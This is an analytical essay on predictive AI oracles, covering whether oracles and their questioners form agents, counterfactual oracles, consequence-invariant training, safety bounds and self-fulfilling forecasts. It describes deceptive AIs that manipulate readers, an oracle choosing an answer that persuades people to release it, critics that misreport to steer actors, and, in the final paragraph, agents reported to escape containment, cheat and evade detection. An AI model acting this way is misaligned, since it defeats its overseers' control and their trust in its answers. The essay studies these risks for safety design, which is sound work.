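In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) distinguish the strength of a search from the amount of information in its goal. They show that, under certain conditions, to avoid catastrophe a very capable maximiser with a fixed goal needs a prohibitive number of bits about what its designer wants. When optimisation is weak enough, however, even a little of this information can lead to better results than none. Their first result assumes that the value of one kind of outcome gives no information about the value of another. That is a strong assumption for cholera, since anyone who regrets ten deaths will also regret a thousand.

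### Asking about rarer successes

The officer could make her success question more selective by raising the threshold for success. Russo analysed a case with 100 options, of which 99 average 0.5 but tend to give results near 0 or 1, while the last averages 0.9 and stays close to it. Copying people whose results passed a fairly high threshold favours the steady option. If the threshold is too high, the volatile options pass it more often, and copying the people who passed does worse than copying people regardless of their results. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) presents a simple gambling game in which models that imitate high-scoring play fail in this way even with infinite data.

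She could instead ask what the officer did in a district that reported no cholera for several seasons in a row, under the same plan. If the seasons are independent, each one triples the odds in favour of vaccination (0.9 ÷ 0.3). After five seasons, vaccination accounts for 71% of the successes. But suppose that one district in a thousand handed out tablets and sends false returns, so it always reports no cholera.

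| Seasons running with no reported cholera | Tablets, honest returns | Vaccination | False returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 26% | 63% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 78% | 22% |
| 30 | Almost none | 30% | 70% |

Asking for a longer run favours the better plan at first, but after about eight seasons it mainly favours fraud, because even a good plan sometimes fails and a false return never does.

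Hubinger and colleagues make this argument about much larger requests. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess was most likely played by two exceptional humans, but by 2022 it was most likely played by a computer. Similarly, if someone asks a model to predict a complete solution to AI alignment, published within a year, the most likely author may be a deceptive AI that wrote it to manipulate its readers. Like the false returns, an AI that could fake any observation does not become a less likely explanation as the request becomes more demanding. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect the model to predict what such an AI would write if a real solution is less probable than the AI's existence.

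They suggest splitting a large task into many modest questions, without feeding the answer to one into the next. A year's research that appears overnight is harder to explain than research that took a year. Splitting has a limit too, because if each question independently has a probability *p* of bringing in a deceptive AI, one can expect to encounter such an AI after about 1/*p* questions. They also suggest that people "ask for less" and use these questions only for things that people could plausibly have produced.

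The argument applies most directly to a model that writes out the solution, because an author can use text to manipulate the reader. If the officer types in a plan and the oracle gives only a probability for it, a deceptive author has less opportunity to manipulate the officer, although the false returns could still distort the probability.

Despite these dangers, Hubinger and colleagues think predicting useful human work is safer than using a predictor directly for planning. They imagine a predictor that forecasts what cameras will show. Someone who always picks the action with the most happy people on camera may end up with people who only look happy. The equivalent at the clinics would be a plan that closes the laboratories that report cholera. If very few officers ever do this, a success question will seldom return that plan, but a best-plan question about reported cases will return it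 whenever it is on the list.

Bengio and colleagues try to reduce this problem in their 2026 design by recording most documents as claims that somebody made. The officer can then ask whether cholera is absent, rather than whether the clinics report that it is absent. They acknowledge that this only partly solves the problem of finding out what a model has learned about the world, since some of that may never be put into words.

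### The planning oracle

Yudkowsky's planning oracle answers a question about which plan is best without a list from the questioner. It searches as hard as an agent would, but does not try to get its plan carried out.

Suppose vaccination gives a 90% chance of a season without cholera if the staff carry it out, but there is only a 20% chance that they will. Tablets give a 30% chance, and there is a 95% chance that the staff will hand them out. If the staff ignore the plan, the chance of a season without cholera is 10%. An agent whose only action is to issue a plan would score vaccination at 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 and tablets at 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.29, so it would recommend tablets. Vaccination's score would rise to 0.82 if the agent could add an invented warning that frightened 90% of the staff into obeying. A planning oracle assumes that the staff will obey, so it scores vaccination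 at 0.9 with or without the warning and has no reason to invent one.

The assumption covers only the people who receive the plan. If vaccination also depends on the villagers' consent, the best plan may include deceiving them, because that raises the chance of success.

The formula also has a problem because it treats obedience as evidence about the world. Staff might agree to a harsh quarantine only when cholera is already spreading and they are afraid. Conditioning on their obedience would then assess the quarantine in a district that already has an outbreak. To find out how the quarantine would work in an ordinary year, the officer should ask what would happen if somebody made the staff obey, whether or not they would have agreed to.

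### Asking for advice

The officer who asks "What should I do about cholera?" hasn't said what they want. Bengio and colleagues do not promise that Scientist AI will converge on the moral truth, even if moral claims can be true or false. It can represent a piece of advice as something a particular person said, without deciding whether the advice is right.

The officer could therefore ask what an experienced epidemiologist would advise. That question has a factual answer, but it will reflect the priorities of the epidemiologist, who may put preventing cholera deaths ahead of caring for the clinic's other patients. Yudkowsky also warned that a system imitating people may have to imitate their planning. If the epidemiologist would have compared forty plans before replying, the oracle may have to compare them too in order to predict the reply accurately.

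## Whether the oracle and its questioner together count as an agent

The fourth premise is that the oracle and its questioner together pursue the questioner's goals. That sounds right for the reservoir manager and nearly as right for a shopkeeper with a pocket calculator, so testing the premise requires a definition of an agent that excludes some things. Under one definition, a thing is an agent to the extent that attributing beliefs and desires to it predicts its behaviour. Under another, it is an agent if it would act differently if its actions had different effects. Bengio and colleagues look for a combination of affordances, intelligence and goal-directedness.

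### Predicting by belief and desire

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term *intentional stance* for the method of predicting what a thing will do by working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, then assuming it will act rationally. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he held that anything this method predicts well really does have beliefs and desires. He did not mean to include objects like lecterns. We could predict that a lectern will stand still by supposing that it wants to stay where it is and believes standing still is the way to do so, but we could already predict that without the method.

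The manager easily meets the test for agency, and so do the manager and oracle together. A visitor who wants to predict the gate settings has to combine the manager's desires with the oracle's beliefs. If he used her own hunches about the river instead, his predictions would be wrong on difficult mornings.

It is harder to say whether the oracle alone is an agent. The best way to predict a very good oracle's answers is to ask what the evidence supports, which amounts to treating it as a rational believer. The intentional stance also involves attributing desires, but the only one it attributes here is the desire to answer correctly, which is the same for every question. On this view, the oracle is at most an agent with a single desire, and it has no preference about whether a town floods.

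Dennett's test relies only on what a thing does, and a choice between two actions provides little evidence. In an ordinary storm the deputy and the saboteur both keep the gates closed, so a visitor who watched for one morning couldn't tell which of them wanted a flood.

### If the actions had different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to fit a pipe reduces the flow, but it isn't an agent because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

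In the paper's worked example, a mouse starts on the middle one of three squares and chooses to go left or right, but ice makes it slip the other way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left finds it with probability 0.30. The mouse will change its choice if it learns that somebody now usually puts the cheese on the left. It will also change its choice if the ice gets so bad that it slips three times in four. A further experiment separates what the mouse wants from what it uses as a means. If its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, because it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese, which it still wants.

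The oracle's only action is its answer, so the experiment changes the effects of its answers without changing the river. Suppose the manager starts doing the opposite of what her calculations recommend. An oracle that wanted the town dry would start misreporting the risks once it had this information. A disinterested predictor would still give a 10% risk of flooding with the gates closed, because the question doesn't depend on how she uses the number. (Forecasts that help to bring about the event they predict are an exception.) The manager, by contrast, changes her action when its effect changes. If an electrician swaps the wires so that the "open" button closes the gates, and tells her, she presses the other button.

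Kenton and colleagues say that whether a borderline system counts as an agent depends on whether one includes the process that created it. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, a trained network whose weights no longer change usually won't count as an agent, even if the training that produced it does. A finished oracle therefore usually isn't an agent, but this isn't very reassuring, since a finished chess program may not be one either.

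If we do count training, the oracle is an agent of a sort, because training adapts its answers to the score, as it did when engineers counted rainy days double. Applying the intentional stance led to the same conclusion. Whether aiming to score well is harmless depends on whether the answers can affect the outcomes they are scored against.

Kenton and colleagues analyse an *actor–critic* system, in which a critic predicts the reward from each action and an actor takes the action with the highest prediction. This is close to an oracle with a manager who always chooses the option it rates highest. Their method identifies two agents with different objectives. The actor's is to get a high prediction for its action, and the critic's is to make that prediction match the reward that follows.

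Suppose a safe action always earns 5, while a risky one earns 0 or 20 with equal probability. An honest critic reports the average rewards, 5 and 10. The actor then takes the risky action, and the critic's prediction is off by 10 every time. If the critic instead reports 4 for the risky action, the actor takes the safe one and earns the predicted 5, so the false 4 is never tested. A critic that reduced its error by any means available would therefore steer the actor away from the action that earns more on average, even though its only objective was accuracy.

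Consequence-invariant training is supposed to block this route. Engineers fix the dataset before training begins, so no answer can change the facts they score it against. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 formal requirement closely resembles the causal test. If two predictors differ only by a reshuffling of future consequences that leaves the prior probabilities unchanged, training must not prefer either one. An oracle actually trained this way would be an agent with respect to its score on old data but not with respect to the river.

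### One agent or two

The actor–critic case also shows how analysing the pair can go wrong. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, pointed out to Kenton and colleagues that it seems reasonable to draw a diagram in which the critic is the only agent and the actor is part of the machinery. The usual analysis of incentives then leads to the conclusion that the system isn't trying to influence the reward, which is plainly false of the system as a whole. Somebody could make the same mistake by showing that a predictor has no incentive to influence the river and inferring that a predictor wired to the gates has none either.

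A coarser diagram can also leave out the critic and show a single agent choosing actions to get reward. Kenton and colleagues accept this as an accurate but less detailed description of the same system. On their account, which variables count as decisions and which as objectives depends on which variables the diagram includes. So there need not be a single right answer to whether the manager and her oracle are one agent or an agent with an instrument. Someone worried about the town needs the coarse description, but investigating a false forecast requires the detailed one.

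The pair can still influence the world in a goal-directed way when the questioner maximises only a *predicted* outcome. Other researchers had proposed a similar design for systems that recommend articles and videos, in which the system would maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, to remove any incentive to change the real user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues found that this depends on where the model comes from. If engineers fitted it to data on how people respond to recommendations, then a change in how people respond changes the predictions, and so changes what the system recommends. By the causal test, the system is then influencing people in a goal-directed way. The manager also maximises only predicted utility, but her oracle learned from real rivers, so her choices still depend on how the gates affect the real river.

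*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adapts the causal definition to require, among other things, that an agent can generate actions towards an objective and has a model of how actions relate to outcomes. A predictive oracle has an excellent model but generates no actions; those come from the manager, who has only a rough model of her own.

Bengio and colleagues' definition gives much the same result, because it requires an agent to have all three properties and the oracle is meant to have no preferences. The oracle's affordances are less clear-cut. Bengio and colleagues concede that one could view even an oracle as an agent that acts on the world indirectly, because users act on its answers. They would find this concerning if the oracle had any goals in the world.

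| Definition | Oracle alone | Questioner alone | The pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | At most an agent that wants to answer correctly | Agent | Agent, with the questioner's desires and the oracle's beliefs |
| Causal test, training not counted | Not an agent | Agent | Agent |
| Causal test, training counted | Agent with respect to its score; not with respect to the world, if training is consequence-invariant | Agent | Agent |
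| Three properties | Not an agent: no goal-directedness and few affordances | Agent, with a person's intelligence | Agent, with the oracle's intelligence added |

Although the definitions differ on whether the oracle alone is an agent, they agree that the oracle and its questioner together are one, but only if the questioner's actions depend on the answers in some consistent way. A man who reads the flood forecasts for amusement does not form a new agent with the oracle, and neither does a manager who reads them and then decides by tossing a coin.

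### The chess classifier

Soon after the 2025 proposal contrasted a chess program with an ordinary classifier, a critic observed that one could easily train a classifier to sort chess moves by quality. The same network would be a classifier if the program printed its grades in a list, and a chess player if somebody labeled the top grade "my move". A language model can likewise be described as merely predicting the next word. We can therefore infer very little about what a system will do from the fact that it can be viewed as something other than an agent.

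LawZero could reply that the word "quality" implies a goal. A move is good or bad only for a player who is trying to achieve something, and whoever graded the training examples assumed that the player wanted to win. The grades would be very different in losing chess, where a player tries to get rid of all his pieces. On this view, the classifier has a preferred outcome built in, unlike the predictor LawZero hopes to train.

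A questioner can easily reintroduce the goal of winning by asking, "If White plays this move, how likely is White to win?" A predictor can learn to answer this factual question from the records of old games. Suppose White has three reasonable moves and the predictor gives them a 62%, 55% and 31% chance of winning. A player who always picks the move with the highest chance will play the same moves the graded classifier would recommend if move quality meant the chance of winning.

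The reply is also weaker than it looks when applied to the classifier itself. A father who wants to lose to his daughter can pick the move with the worst grade as easily as the move with a 31% chance of winning. The grades reflect someone else's idea of a good move, and the user may want a bad one. Whether a network's output scale is named after winning or is neutral doesn't settle whether the network wants to win.

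How a network learned its ratings is more informative. Suppose two networks rate every move identically, but engineers fitted one to the results of old games and trained the other by having it play its top-rated moves and reinforcing whatever led to wins. The engineers then change the rule so that the lowest-rated move is played, and train both networks again. The first comes out the same, because the old games haven't changed. The second learns to give the best move the lowest rating, because that is now how it wins. If the causal test takes training into account, the second network counts as an agent with the goal of winning and the first does not.

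LawZero has a better reply, and defenders of the proposal have argued along these lines. A powerful agent is worrying because it gives the outputs that bring about a certain result. Those outputs have to change when people plan to respond differently, whereas the correct answer to a factual question usually stays the same. Acting on an oracle's answers therefore does not make the oracle as much of an agent as any other system.

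Training methods differ in how much they depend on outcomes. At the extreme, a system might take several actions a second for years and be rewarded for a company's share price. Current language models trained by reinforcement are rewarded for shorter tasks, where fewer outside events come between action and reward, and a predictor trained on a fixed dataset is not rewarded for anything that happens in the world. The share-price system seems likely to become a powerful agent, and the predictor much less likely. But if a predictor needs more computing power to reach the same ability, and more computing power makes accidental agency more likely, the predictor loses some of this advantage, though nobody seems to have worked out how much.

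When the questioner asks for the probability of winning, the reply still applies to the network but not to the game. White wins as often with a disinterested predictor as with a program trained to win. The difference matters mainly to the person asking, who can stop or decide to let his daughter win. Training has given the predictor no incentive to distort its figures to prevent this.

### The person was an agent already

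One could object from the other side that the answer is obvious. The manager had goals and gates before she had an oracle. A predictive oracle is like a very good barometer, and nobody thinks a farmer creates a new agent by buying a barometer.

This seems right about whose goal it is. Sven Nyholm reached a similar conclusion about machines that do much more on their own. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), he argued that self-driving cars and military robots have a fairly sophisticated kind of agency, but that we should understand it as collaboration with the people who initiate, supervise and manage what the machines do. A predictive oracle has a weaker claim to agency than a self-driving car because it only answers questions and doesn't steer anything.

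How much the pair can achieve is a separate matter. Suppose a burglar wants to open a safe with a million possible combinations. At five seconds per attempt, trying them all would take about 58 days. An oracle given some information about the owner's habits predicts a 90% chance that the right combination is one of ten, which the burglar can try in under a minute. The oracle doesn't change the burglar's goal, but it greatly shortens the search that the owner was relying on to protect the safe.

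Bengio and colleagues suggest a measurable statistical sign of intention: reliably producing an outcome that behaviour not aimed at it would almost never produce. They propose it for detecting hidden intentions in a predictor, but one can also apply it to the burglar and the oracle as a pair. Ten random attempts have a 1 in 100,000 chance of opening the safe, while the burglar with the oracle opens it nine times in ten. By this measure, the pair is far more effectively goal-directed than the burglar was alone, and all of the desire to open the safe came from him.

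The three-property definition explains why adding an oracle can matter so much. The burglar had a goal and the ability to act but lacked the knowledge, which was all the oracle had. Removing the oracle's goal-directedness removes the danger that it will pursue something of its own, but the pair still has more intelligence than the questioner had alone.

The barometer comparison also assumes that a person is involved. Suppose that each morning a short script queries the oracle for the flood risk after pressing each of two buttons, then presses the one with the lower risk. The script alone is as inert as a thermostat, and the oracle alone has no goal for the gates. But if the electrician swaps the wires and a note of this enters the context of the next query, the two forecasts swap and the script presses the other button. The script and the oracle therefore pass the causal test together, although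 neither passes alone. *AI Safety* (2026) describes Scientist AI working in a similar arrangement, where an agentic scaffold might propose installing a software patch and the predictor forecasts the consequences. If the manager wrote the script and then went on holiday, the goal would still be hers, but the combined system at the reservoir would be pursuing it without her.

### Replacing one half at a time

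If the goal belongs to the questioner, it should change when the questioner is replaced, but not when only the oracle is. At the reservoir, one can test this by replacing the manager with the saboteur and keeping the same oracle, or by keeping the manager and giving her a different but equally accurate oracle.

| Who asks | Which oracle | What the pair works towards |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | The first | A dry town |
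| Saboteur | The first | A flooded town |
| Manager | The second, equally accurate | A dry town |

Whoever runs the test has to vary the circumstances until people with different goals would act differently, because a single morning may not reveal the difference. If the deputy and the saboteur exchange places in an ordinary storm, the gates stay closed and the exchange seems to make no difference. But before very heavy rain, when closed gates carry a 46% flood risk, only the deputy opens them.

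*The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) describes an optimising system as a part of the universe that moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations, and proposes *redirectability* as a further property. Kenton and colleagues raise a more general difficulty with using redirectability to find the agent, which is that changing almost anything changes the outcome. If the gates rust halfway open, the town is more likely to flood, but nobody would say that the hinges had supplied the goal.

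One way round this is to check whether the system acts to restore the old outcome. When the gates rust, the manager adds the rust to her queries, opens the gates earlier and sends for a mechanic. When the saboteur replaces her, nothing at the reservoir corrects for the change. The oracle keeps giving him accurate forecasts, which he uses to flood the town.

The test can still put the goal in the wrong place, because two oracles can be equally accurate on average but make mistakes in different cases. Suppose that northern storms threaten the east bank of the town and southern storms the west bank. Both are equally common, and the true flood risk with the gates closed is 10% in each. One oracle reports 10% for northern storms and 5% for southern ones, and the other reports the reverse. With the manager's usual costs, she should open the gates when the risk with them closed is above 6.5%, so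 the first oracle leads her to open them only in northern storms and the second only in southern storms. Replacing the first oracle with the second moves most of the flooding from the west bank to the east. The manager has no preference between the banks, but a resident who looked at the records might reasonably think that someone favored one of them. To rule this out, the two oracles would have to agree on the answers that determine her actions, which equal average accuracy doesn't guarantee.

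A vague question can reverse the result. Suppose the health officer with the cholera outbreak asks only what she should do, and the oracle answers as an experienced epidemiologist would. A different officer who asks the same thing will get the same plan, while an oracle imitating a finance director would give a different one. The plan then depends on the oracle rather than the officer, because she left the oracle to fill in the goal. The same thing happens if she asks precise questions but approves whatever plan comes first on the list.

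It is also hard to separate two parties who want the same thing. When Kenton and colleagues tried their method on a person and a robot that both work to satisfy the person's preferences, it wrongly assigned every decision to a single agent. A manager with an assistant that also wanted the town dry would be a similar case. If someone indifferent replaced either of them, the other might still keep the town dry, and then neither replacement would reveal that two agents had shared that goal.

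## Goals that enter without the questioner choosing them

The first premise is that the oracle has no goals, and the fourth is that the oracle and questioner together pursue the questioner's goals. Both would be wrong if something biased the reservoir manager's forecasts towards a result she never asked for. She might not notice, since she sees only a probability and usually has nothing to compare it with.

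### Rewards for what an answer brings about

The most direct way to give an oracle a goal is to reward it for what happens after people read its answers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) analyses a deliberately pessimistic case. It assumes that an extremely intelligent oracle chooses answers to maximise its reward, that release from confinement brings the highest possible reward, and that at least one possible answer, *e*, would lead its readers to release it. Such an oracle gives the answer *e* whatever question people ask.

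The model assumes the motive to escape without explaining where it comes from. Engineers could remove the incentive to manipulate readers by switching the oracle off before anyone reads what it wrote, but then it would have no incentive to be right either.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's *counterfactual oracle* keeps the second incentive without the first.

1. Someone asks for a number *F* that nobody knows yet, such as a company's profit next year, and the oracle answers *o*.
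2. A random device decides whether to erase the answer, with a probability of, say, 1%.
3. After an erasure, nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits for the true value of *F* and rewards the oracle for being close to it.
4. Otherwise the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

In symbols, the reward is

R = I × S(*F*, *o*),

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a *proper scoring rule*, a score that is highest on average for an honest report. One example is −(*F* − *o*)², and the logarithmic score for rain forecasts is another. The best answer is the value of *F* to expect if nobody reads the answer. Writing *e* gains nothing, because the oracle earns a reward only when no reader can act on what it wrote.

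A test of the design used 26 fictional companies whose investors react to forecasts. When a forecast is published, a company's profit becomes 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A small neural network learned only from the erased answers, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published answers. If a company would have made 6 without a forecast, the trained network answers 6, and publication raises the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true exactly, but the counterfactual oracle is not rewarded for finding it.

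This protection has drawbacks. With a 1% chance of erasure, the oracle learns from only one question in a hundred. After an erasure, nobody may ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer. Some questions also require an experiment. The manager can get a useful answer about closing the gates in a storm only if somebody closes them in a storm after an erasure. The automatic system must also be impossible to manipulate, because the oracle can now get a reward only through that system.

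### Training that ignores consequences

The counterfactual oracle still maximises reward, but its designers arrange things so that manipulation earns it no extra reward. Bengio and colleagues took some inspiration from previous work on disconnecting an oracle in this way, but their consequence-invariant training acts earlier. It restricts the score engineers use, the rule they use to adjust the predictor, and how they choose among its saved versions.

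Engineers can introduce a goal without noticing when they choose among saved versions of an oracle. Suppose they have five versions of a flood oracle that do equally well on old records. They try each version for a year in a different valley and keep the one with the fewest errors. One version exaggerates the danger of closing the gates, so the manager there never closes them, and floods in her valley become rare and easy to forecast. The engineers keep that version because of its effect on the valley, even though nobody rewarded it for any answer. Under consequence-invariant training, they may compare versions only on data fixed in advance.

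Engineers may still penalise a predictor for giving the wrong probability of a flood, but never for the flood itself. The correct probability here is the *Bayesian posterior*, which is calculated by starting with a broad range of possible causal explanations and reweighting them by how well they account for the dataset. The training loss measures how far the predictor is from this posterior and is zero only when the two agree on every query.

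The paper illustrates the formal requirement about reshuffled futures with a number that moves one step up or down at a time, where the published forecast influences the direction. Training must treat a predictor and its mirror image alike, so it can't favour one that pushes the number towards +5 over one that pushes it towards −5. A predictor that is itself symmetric can't steer towards +5 from both sides, but it could still steer towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues point out this gap and add that outsiders would find it difficult to test whether training meets the requirement.

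### What the safety bound claims

Training might also produce a dangerous predictor by accident. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical account of the design by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, argues that neither a randomly initialised network nor the posterior it is meant to approach has coherent goals. The difficulty is keeping the network from acquiring goals as training moves it towards the posterior.

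The safety bound of Bengio and colleagues addresses this stretch. They first choose a harm, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind a guardrail raises the log-odds of that harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering at all. (The log-odds of a probability *p* are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*).) They then sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when engineers initialise networks at random, and let C be the largest factor by which training increases a band's share. The bound is

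probability that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

The proof is that the share of dangerous predictors within each band is at most C × R, so their average share across the bands is too. With invented values of one in a billion for R and 1,000 for C, the probability would be at most one in a million. According to the paper, neither R nor C can be computed directly in practice.

The argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. Suppose a predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's messages, and seriously harming 100 users would take 100 wrongly approved messages to each. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 mistakes is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and their theorem does not assume independence.

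Without independence, the number could be very different. A predictor that wrongly treated isolation as good for anxious people might approve all 10,000 messages because of that one error. If one in a hundred predictors in a band made that error, R would be at least one in a hundred. Bengio and colleagues expect such a broad misunderstanding to conflict with other evidence and so increase the training loss. But they acknowledge that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the loss hardly penalises the mistakes that matter for the harm.

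The theorem assumes that C is limited. Consequence-invariant training makes this more plausible, since the training signal doesn't specifically favour dangerous predictors. But dangerous predictors might happen to share some feature that training favours for other reasons, and then C could be large.

The target posterior must also be safe to use behind the guardrail for the whole period of use, because many individually acceptable answers can add up to an unacceptable effect. The data must not have been selected to steer the posterior's conclusions. The bound measures danger by the posterior's probabilities, so if the data contain no sign of a hazard, neither the predictor nor the bound will account for it.

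Researchers could refute a claimed value of R by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find them would not prove that R is small. Readers who doubt the assumption about C can rely instead on the simpler result that, with enough computation, the predictor approaches the posterior and becomes as safe as the posterior. That result does not cover a predictor that stops before then. The first premise is therefore a design target, supported by an argument with several untested parts.

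### Forecasts that make themselves true

Even a perfectly accurate oracle can leave a choice open when its forecast influences the event. In 2023, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, gave the example of a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a bank run, in which customers rush to withdraw their money. The customers read the forecast before they decide. If the newspaper announces a probability *p*, the actual probability becomes

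f(*p*) = *p* − 1.5 (*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

The last term is zero when *p* is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so announcing any of those values makes it accurate. The table gives the results of several announcements and the average squared error each would have.

| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance after the announcement | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 30% | 24.6% | 0.19 |
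| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.05 |

Announcing 10% and announcing 90% are both perfectly accurate and have the same average squared error. Accuracy is therefore no basis for choosing between them, even though one probably saves the bank and the other probably ruins it.

An oracle trained to minimise squared error while accounting for its own influence would announce 100%. That forecast is wrong by more than five percentage points, but it makes a run so likely that the outcome is easy to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases like this, in which the best-scoring report is inaccurate. When there are only two outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, they can design a rule that keeps the best report as close to accurate as they like. With three or more outcomes, no rule can do this in general.

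Another remedy is to make several predictors compete. *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* describes a scheme in which a more predictable world helps all of them equally, so none gains an advantage by making it more predictable. The incentive to influence events returns if a predictor can do so by means other than its predictions, for example by bribing the favourite in an election to withdraw and then predicting that the rival will win.

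An accurate forecast also doesn't have to resemble what would have happened without it. *Predicting perverse donors* describes a donor who would give about £1,000,000 if nobody made a prediction but, if the oracle names an amount, gives within a pound of it. Almost any prediction would then be accurate. The essay acknowledges that such a donor is implausible, but notes that self-fulfilling predictions do occur in politics.

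LawZero's design handles the bank case by separating prediction from publication. The scaffold queries the predictor for the probability of a run *if* the newspaper announced 10%, then repeats the query for other figures. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions is still an open problem. If it can be solved, the scaffold can search for figures that would be accurate once announced. If there are several, it has to choose among them by explicit, audited criteria, such as the lowest predicted harm.

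At the bank, that criterion would presumably select 10%. A speculator who had bet on the bank's collapse could write a criterion that selected 90%, and every forecast he published would still be accurate. A regulator who suspected the bank of hiding losses might prefer a run now to a larger one next year. So whoever writes the criteria chooses between the outcomes, and that may not be the person who asked the question. A depositor who consults the newspaper's oracle, for example, did not choose its criteria and may never have seen them.

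Sometimes no announcement would be accurate. Suppose the central bank steps in only when the announced risk of a bank run is at least 50%, and that this reduces the actual risk from 90% to 5%. Bengio and colleagues allow the scaffold to pick an announcement that roughly minimises the gap between the forecast and the result. In whole percentages, announcing 49% gives the smallest gap, 41 points, but leaves a 90% chance of a run. Announcing 50% gives a gap of 45 points but reduces the chance to 5%. Choosing the smallest gap therefore means choosing the announcement that makes a run much more likely, even though the rule refers only to accuracy.

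A counterfactual oracle avoids the choice by giving up some accuracy. If the chance of a run without any forecast is 20%, it answers 20%, even though publishing that figure would lower the chance to 15.8%. The reservoir manager mostly avoids the problem because when she asks what will happen if she opens the gates, her question already fixes what she will do, and the forecast doesn't affect the river.

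### What the question leaves out

Questioners leave things unsaid, and the oracle has to fill them in. Suppose the manager asks how likely it is that the dam is safe this year. She might mean that the wall will hold (99% likely) or that the town will stay dry (60% likely). Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to treat this ambiguity as uncertainty instead of settling confidently on the wrong reading. If the two readings are equally likely, the answer is the average, 79.5%, which isn't the correct probability under either reading.

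The weights come from how other people have used the phrase. If most documents about safe dams are by engineers who worry about walls, the first reading might get a weight of 90%, and the answer would rise to 95.1%. The manager would get a reassuring number because other people worry about something different. The answer would reflect priorities she did not choose, even though the oracle isn't steering towards any outcome. If she notices the ambiguity, she can avoid this by asking about the wall and the town separately. The design can help her notice by returning the intermediate statements it used along with the number.

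Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a *low-bandwidth oracle*, which may choose only from a short list of answers that people consider safe. They suggest that a sufficiently intelligent one could work out what its users want without being told, which would make it useful for aims that people recognise only when they see them. For example, it could recommend a research project from a list. The users would fund that project and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better they judged its choice.

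An oracle trained this way predicts the judges' opinion. If they assess projects after two years, it will favour projects that look impressive after two years, even if the person asking hoped for a cure within twenty years. The reward also depends on what happens after people read the answer, so the design relies on the short list to rule out dangerous answers.

A taxonomy reported by pedrochaves and colleagues separates question-answerers from advisors, which work out what people ought to do and would need a full account of human values. According to the taxonomy, the two may be hard to tell apart. "Is the dam safe?" is partly a request for advice because it leaves the oracle to decide which dangers count, whereas "Will water enter the town before Friday?" leaves it much less to decide.

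### Choosing how to think

In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that selecting correct beliefs is already a kind of optimisation. He adds that a powerful answerer needs goals to decide how to think, because it has to plan what to learn, extract what matters from its observations, and perhaps improve its own program.

One reply is that the oracle does have a goal, but that this isn't a problem if the goal is only to answer questions correctly. Nor does the rarity of good answers among all possible outputs show that the machine has wider goals, because its designers worked to make it produce good answers rather than picking it at random.

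The reply depends on what "nothing else" means. Two programs might both choose which calculation to do next but have different goals. One maximises the number of correct answers it will ever give. Buying more computers or preventing anyone from switching it off would increase that number. The other has ten seconds on a fixed machine and chooses the calculation most likely to reduce its error on the current question, so more computers next year would not improve its score. Yudkowsky's argument shows that a capable oracle must choose its calculations, but not that it must maximise the number of correct answers it will ever give.

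Bengio and colleagues want something like the second. In their system, a component called the Explainer proposes statements that may help answer a question. For a flood forecast, it might propose that the snow in the hills is melting. The predictor then estimates how likely each statement is and uses those estimates in its answer. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the part that generates ideas can be less neutral than the part that judges them, much as a court can hear a biased witness if the judge is impartial.

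The boundary is harder to maintain when the system can use tools. Bengio and colleagues would let the system look things up only to reduce its error on the current query, and would never train the predictor to steer the world through its requests. Reading a river gauge seems to fit this rule. Asking the staff to install another gauge would also reduce the error, but doing so changes the valley, and someone has to decide whether to allow it.

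Goals could also remain in anything the network has learned that the Explainer's explanations leave out. For this risk, Bengio and colleagues rely on the argument that dangerous predictors are rare.

### Systems trained by trial and error

Many current AI agents don't have these protections. In a post of 11 September 2026, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio wrote that agents had recently escaped containment, cheated on tasks, tried to avoid detection and worked together towards goals nobody had specified, including cyberattacks.

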